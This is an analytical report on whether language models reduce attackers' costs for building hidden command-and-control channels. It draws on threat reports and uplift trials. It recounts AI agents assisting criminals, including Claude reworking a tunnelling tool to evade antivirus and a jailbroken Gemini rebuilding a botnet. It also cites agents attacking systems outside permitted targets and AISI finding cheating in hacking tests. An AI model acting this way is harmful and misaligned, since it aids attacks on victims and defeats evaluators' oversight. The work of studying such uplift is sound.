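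Security companies are automating malware analysis. Google (2026) describes an AI agent that examines multi-stage malware, carries evidence from one stage to the next and extracts details that defenders can search for. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes another product, which uses Gemini to defend against autonomous attacks. In both sources Google is describing a product it sells, and neither reports a measured reduction in detection time.

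Defenders are more likely to gain from automation when they look for behaviour. A large security company can compare activity across many customers, a comparison that an attacker can't easily reproduce in a laboratory. The attacker's agents may also be recognisable. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system. The agents used standard tools but left distinct traces of how they worked. Automation speeds up the attackers' work but also gives defenders these new traces to look for, although attackers may learn to remove them.

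## Do language models lower the cost of designing hidden channels?

Language models have probably made malware with hidden traffic cheaper to program and run. There is much less evidence that they have made the hiding itself cheaper to design, partly because design may never have been the main expense. Beginners may now be able to do things they couldn't do before, while experts mainly save time.

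### What attackers could already copy

How much effort a language model saves an attacker depends on what the attacker could use without one. Attackers who wanted to hide their traffic already had a lot to draw on. Code for sending commands in pings and DNS look-ups dates from 1997, and Invoke-PSImage has put scripts into pictures since 2017. In 2014, Wendzel and colleagues published a survey that sorted 109 published techniques by principle. Cobalt Strike can make its traffic resemble a popular website's. An attacker could therefore get a hidden channel without designing one. Nobody caught a botnet receiving commands over DNS until 14 years after the 1997 code, which suggests that few attackers wanted such a channel.

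The drawback of public tools is that defenders can study them too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations. The criminal had Claude alter an existing tunnelling tool so that antivirus software would not recognise it. When the first attempts failed, Claude suggested other changes. It also wrote new code to do the same job without any of the original tool's components.

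The criminal needed only an unfamiliar version of an old way to move data. A competent programmer could have written one before language models existed, but it would have required a fee or several days' work. Language models may contribute to hidden traffic mainly in this way, by producing private versions of publicly known methods.

### A botnet run in plain Russian

TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* provides the most detailed record of a less skilled attacker. The security company's researchers obtained 200 logs of one man's sessions with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, from March and April 2026. The man, who called himself bandcampro, controlled eight computers at a dental clinic. He typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and Gemini sent the commands.

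When firewalls and antivirus programs began to block his connections, bandcampro decided to move the botnet to a new server with a different design. He first had the AI write a guide to the old system, then told Gemini to study the migration. Gemini unpacked the code, started the new server and corrected errors as they came up. The server was running six minutes after he gave the instruction.

Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) also puts the six minutes in its headline, but the botnet wasn't working by then. When bandcampro returned from a break an hour and a half later, Gemini reported that none of the infected machines had connected. Gemini took another 52 minutes to find that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic. Ten minutes later, bandcampro had shut down the old server and all the machines had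 reconnected. The whole move took two hours and 40 minutes, not counting the time spent on the guide, which is still fast for someone who did none of the debugging himself.

TrendAI credits Gemini with all of the coding, 80% of the design and 90% of the debugging, but does not explain how it measured shares of design. It also counted the words in the logs and found that Gemini wrote 89% and bandcampro 11%. That is about eight to one, though TrendAI also gives the ratio as twelve to one. Models write at length, so word count is a poor measure of who did the work.

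How much Gemini saves depends on what its user would have done without it. TrendAI's researchers think an experienced developer could have written the botnet's code within a day. The code used no techniques for avoiding detection, and the infected machines contacted the server every few seconds, a regular pattern that defenders already look for. Gemini would therefore have saved an expert about a day of programming. Without it, bandcampro might have hired somebody, bought a ready-made kit or given up. Lyons (2026), in *A Russian speaker and jailbroken Gemini went on a hacking spree*, repeats TrendAI's description of him as "low-skilled" and reports that stolen API keys were his only "real cost".

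But bandcampro was not a complete beginner. He already had a working botnet before the move, and he had run an online community for five years as part of his frauds. According to the logs, he also failed to get a self-spreading program, because Gemini refused to build one and he moved on to other tasks. An attempt to break into a company with stolen passwords failed because the session became too long for the model to keep track of.

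By the end, three text files totalling about five kilobytes contained everything a new AI session needed to rebuild the botnet. TrendAI warns that criminals could share such files far more easily than a conventional hacking service. It does not report anyone other than bandcampro using them.

### Which costs fall?

A hidden channel takes at least five kinds of work: learning what is possible, programming the channel, testing it, setting up the servers and accounts, and running it every day. The evidence on whether language models reduce this work is different for each kind.

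The research on hidden channels was already public, but much of it is in technical papers that a beginner would struggle to follow. A beginner can ask a language model to explain them. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw hackers, probably from the Chinese group APT41, give Gemini the documentation for public tools and ask what the tools did and how to use them. An expert would gain less from such help. Neither can learn from a model what normal traffic looks like inside a particular victim's network, which they must know to imitate that traffic well.

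The best-documented saving is in *programming*. A coding agent wrote most of VoidLink and all of the code in bandcampro's new system. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and found that 560 of them (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Attackers evidently find models useful for this, although the figure doesn't show how much time they saved.

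Language models save less effort on testing, and the saving is less certain. A hidden channel has to keep working when packets go missing or a server restarts, and code that looks right can still fail. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use, in October 2026, and that hundreds of supposed attack programs for the flaws appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

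Agents can do some of the testing themselves, as Gemini did when it corrected the server's errors, but people still check a lot of the output. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Of the 159 who used language models for this work, about 75% checked the output substantially before relying on it. Some of the time that models save on writing code therefore goes into checking it.

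*Infrastructure.* Models reduce the work of setting up servers and domain names, but don't make them cheaper to rent. Anthropic says GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation, used AI to choose and register domain names and to configure the servers that sent its deceptive emails. An attacker who depends on a hosted model also has to replace any account or key that the AI company disables. Stolen keys make this cheaper, and bandcampro used 73 keys that were probably stolen.

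*Operation.* Automation can save attackers a lot of labour. Anthropic describes single operators who handled dozens of victims at once. But automation may also make attackers easier to notice. According to Otto's summary, Google's analysts concluded that the automated tools they studied gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. An attacker gains little from well-hidden C2 traffic if the agent sending the commands is easy to detect elsewhere on the network.

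| Cost | Likely saving for a beginner | Likely saving for an expert | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Large | Small | Individual cases |
| Programming | Large | Moderate to large | Leaked files, session logs, banned accounts |
| Testing | Uncertain | Small to moderate | A survey and individual cases |
| Infrastructure | Moderate, in set-up time only | Small | Individual cases |
| Operation | Large | Large with many victims | Individual cases |

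The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has published measurements for the separate costs of a hidden channel.

A saving on one cost may have a limited effect on the total. If a task accounts for a share p of the work and a model makes it s times faster, the remaining work as a share of the original is

(1 − p) + p ÷ s

Suppose an implant takes 20 days to build and deploy, including eight days of programming. If a model makes programming ten times faster, the total falls to 12.8 days, a saving of 36%. Even if programming took no time, the other 12 days would remain. To save much more, the attacker also needs help with testing and set-up, which coding agents have begun to provide.

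The same formula applies to design. If choosing and planning the disguise took one of the 20 days, a model that did it instantly would save only 5% of the time. The documented cases are all of this kind, with design taking a small share of the time. For a channel that imitates nothing in the public literature, design might take most of the time, and a model that was good at it would make a large difference.

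### Experiments with and without AI

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving the same tasks to people with and without AI. Several studies have done this for hacking in general, but none of those described here tested the design of hidden channels.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports on the trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Most struggled even with AI, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges. The difference AI made was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

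*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 follow-up from the same organisation, reached a very different conclusion about newer systems. It found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The study compared how AI agents and humans performed. That is good evidence of what the agents can do, but a beginner also has to choose a goal for the agent and recognise when it has gone wrong.

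Yu and colleagues found that using an AI coding tool had a large effect in a trial with 40 participants. They paired people with similar penetration testing experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network. The researchers checked each reported weakness against recordings of the participant's work and scored its severity from one to eight points.

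| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Attacked something outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, either person in a pair would be equally likely to score higher, and a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about once in 2,500 trials. The median score with AI was more than four times the median without it, but the highest scorer did not have AI. Models seem to have helped typical testers more than they raised the top score.

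The agent still needed people. When Yu and colleagues ran it once on its own, it scored 76, more than the average participant with AI, but it never got into the internal network, which most participants with AI did. Those participants stepped in 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight and a half minutes each, most often to tell the agent what to do next.

Participants with AI made 505 attempts against systems outside the permitted area, compared with eight by those without. Four people made most of the 505, but even without them such attempts were much more common with AI. Attacking forbidden systems breaks the terms of a penetration tester's job. It also matters for hidden traffic, because a spy who does it creates extra traffic for defenders to notice.

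Either the participants' skill or the AI they used could explain why one trial found little effect and the other a large one. RAND studied less skilled people using AI from 2025, while Yu and colleagues studied people with testing experience using a newer coding agent. Sperisen and colleagues' follow-up suggests that the age of the models matters a lot.

There is also evidence that the benefit of AI agents depends on the user's skill. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The agents made experienced teams much more productive, while less skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those with agents may have differed in other ways. The company Hack The Box both supplied the data and published the analysis.

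*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a possible reason. Participants with little or no experience of AI met AI errors more often (42%) than AI experts did (17%). Some participants passed on the model's suggestions without seeming to assess them. The median time between a suggestion and its approval was 14 seconds. Someone building a hidden channel this way might not notice that it would fail on a busy network.

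Other research tests the malware that models write. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) pairs real malicious scripts with plain-language descriptions that models can work from, and evaluates the models' programs by examining the code and running it in an isolated system. Such a benchmark can show whether a model can write malware, but not how much time or skill it saves an attacker unless people do the same task for comparison.

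### A new era or cheaper labour?

Companies that investigate attacks describe the effect of AI very differently, but their findings conflict less than their wording. Check Point Research announced a "new era" of AI-generated malware after discovering how VoidLink was made. It argued that earlier examples had come mostly from inexperienced attackers or had largely copied what open-source tools could do, while VoidLink showed that AI could greatly increase the speed and scale of a capable developer's work. This claim is about who can build a complex framework and how fast, and it could be true even if none of the framework's disguises were new.

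None of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 publication depended on an entirely novel technique. Reconnaissance, tool development and the processing of stolen data used to require teams of skilled people, but AI now does much of this work. Anthropic argues that this lowers the cost of each attack while the potential profit stays about the same, so targets that were not worth attacking before become worthwhile.

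The argument could extend to hidden traffic. An attacker who would not spend a week disguising traffic might do it if it took an hour. Hidden channels would then become more common without becoming more advanced. But attackers also need a reason to hide their traffic, and the ShinyHunters affiliates moved huge amounts of data by ordinary routes even though they had Claude to help them.

Google's assessment has changed several times in a year. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers no longer used AI just for productivity gains, because some had deployed new kinds of AI-enabled malware. Three months later it again emphasised productivity, including in C2 development, and said it had not yet seen government-backed hackers achieve breakthrough capabilities. Both statements can be true if the new malware had so far made little difference.

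By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that a criminal group used an AI coding tool to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and keys in less than six hours. In November Google's analysts described what they believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. According to Otto, they said the barrier to entry was low and that attackers were highly likely to keep using such systems. These are strong claims, but they concern the speed and scale of break-ins more than hiding traffic afterwards.

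The yearly review of data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company, is more restrained. CGTN (2026) quotes its conclusion that the main impact of AI is "currently operational", meaning that attackers use it to automate techniques defenders already know how to detect. TechTarget reports that this conclusion is based on a finding that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Verizon added that rapid progress might already have made its assessment obsolete.

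This does not independently confirm Anthropic's view, because Verizon used Anthropic's data and worked with Anthropic on the analysis. The 2.5% figure is also a weak test of novelty in hidden traffic. Guru and colleagues sorted 13,873 observed actions into MITRE ATT&CK's categories, and all of them fitted. But ATT&CK has only one entry for steganography in C2 traffic, so a new method and a copied one would be classified the same way. The figure does show that attackers rarely asked for help with unusual types of attack.

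British government bodies have focused on what the models can do. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study on using AI for defence, says recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos, brought a "step-change" in AI's cybersecurity capabilities. The AI Security Institute measures security tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them, and estimates the length of task that the best models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. At the new rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the old one.

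If the trend also holds for network programming, models would soon be able to build a hidden channel that takes an expert several days, if they can't already. But the institute's estimate covers security tasks in general, and an attacker may not want a hidden channel even if a model can build one.

All of these organisations also have their own interests. Check Point sells protection against malware, while Anthropic and Google sell the models and want to be seen to police them. This is a reason to give more weight to their logs and files than to their claims about new eras and turning points.

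### What case reports leave out

Anthropic defines uplift as the harm caused with AI compared with the harm caused without it. When an attacker has used AI, investigators can observe only the harm that occurred and have to estimate what would have happened without AI. TrendAI's estimate of one day for an experienced developer is unusually specific, but it is still a guess about someone other than bandcampro.

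Publishers also choose striking cases, as Anthropic did. Suppose that 1,000 people use a model to try to build a hidden channel, 20 succeed, and a company describes the five most impressive successes. Readers see five successes and no failures. If 15 of the 1,000 would have succeeded without AI, the model raised the number of successes by a third. If only five would have, it quadrupled them. The company could publish the same five cases in either situation.

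Larger collections have similar problems. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because they had enough detail about what each had done, which may have favoured active or careless users. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

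The score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. It indicates how worrying a case is but doesn't compare the attacker's results with and without AI. Guru and colleagues also found that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. This fits the idea that AI lets unskilled people do serious damage, but it could also mean that analysts find skill hard to judge from conversations with a model.

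Other cases never come to light. AI companies can't see what people do with downloaded models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Check Point Research asked how many other sophisticated programs AI had built without leaving any evidence. The answer is unknown, and the lack of evidence is equally consistent with very few such programs and with many.

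The known cases may understate AI's effect because some successes go undetected, or overstate it because some failures go unreported. Undetected successes are probably a bigger problem for hidden channels than for most malware, since the best channels are the least likely to be found.

### What a sound measurement would record

Participants in a trial of hidden channels could rebuild an old, fully documented method that defenders already detect, rather than invent a new one, and use it to send harmless data inside a closed laboratory. The organisers would randomly decide who gets a language model. Everyone should have a search engine and the existing public tools, because otherwise the model's measured benefit would include reductions in effort that a free download could provide.

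The organisers would separately record the hours spent on reading, programming, testing, set-up and operation, and what participants paid for AI and servers. They would also note how skilled each participant was beforehand, how often an expert had to help, and how many people gave up. To avoid mostly measuring how fast a model writes code, the trial should count a channel as successful only if the data arrives complete under ordinary network conditions, including lost packets and restarts.

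They would also have to check how participants and models got their results. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability. An agent that copies the hidden message to the receiver by another route might appear to have built a working channel. Yu and colleagues avoided a similar problem by accepting only weaknesses that their recordings confirmed.

The number of participants matters as well. For the usual standards in such trials (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number needed in each group is approximately

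7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

where a and b are the shares of people who succeed without and with AI. If AI raises success from 20% to 40%, each group needs about 80 people, roughly the size of RAND's trial if its 157 participants formed two equal groups. If AI raises success only from 20% to 30%, each group needs about 290. A trial of RAND's size could easily miss an improvement of that kind, so its lack of a significant result doesn't mean that AI had no effect.

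The organisers would also need separate results for beginners and experts, which would make the trial even larger, and they would have to repeat it as models improve. RAND's participants finished in January 2026, and by June RAND researchers had concluded that newer AI was much more capable. Keeping the tasks and scoring the same each time would let researchers tell an improvement in the models from a change in the test.
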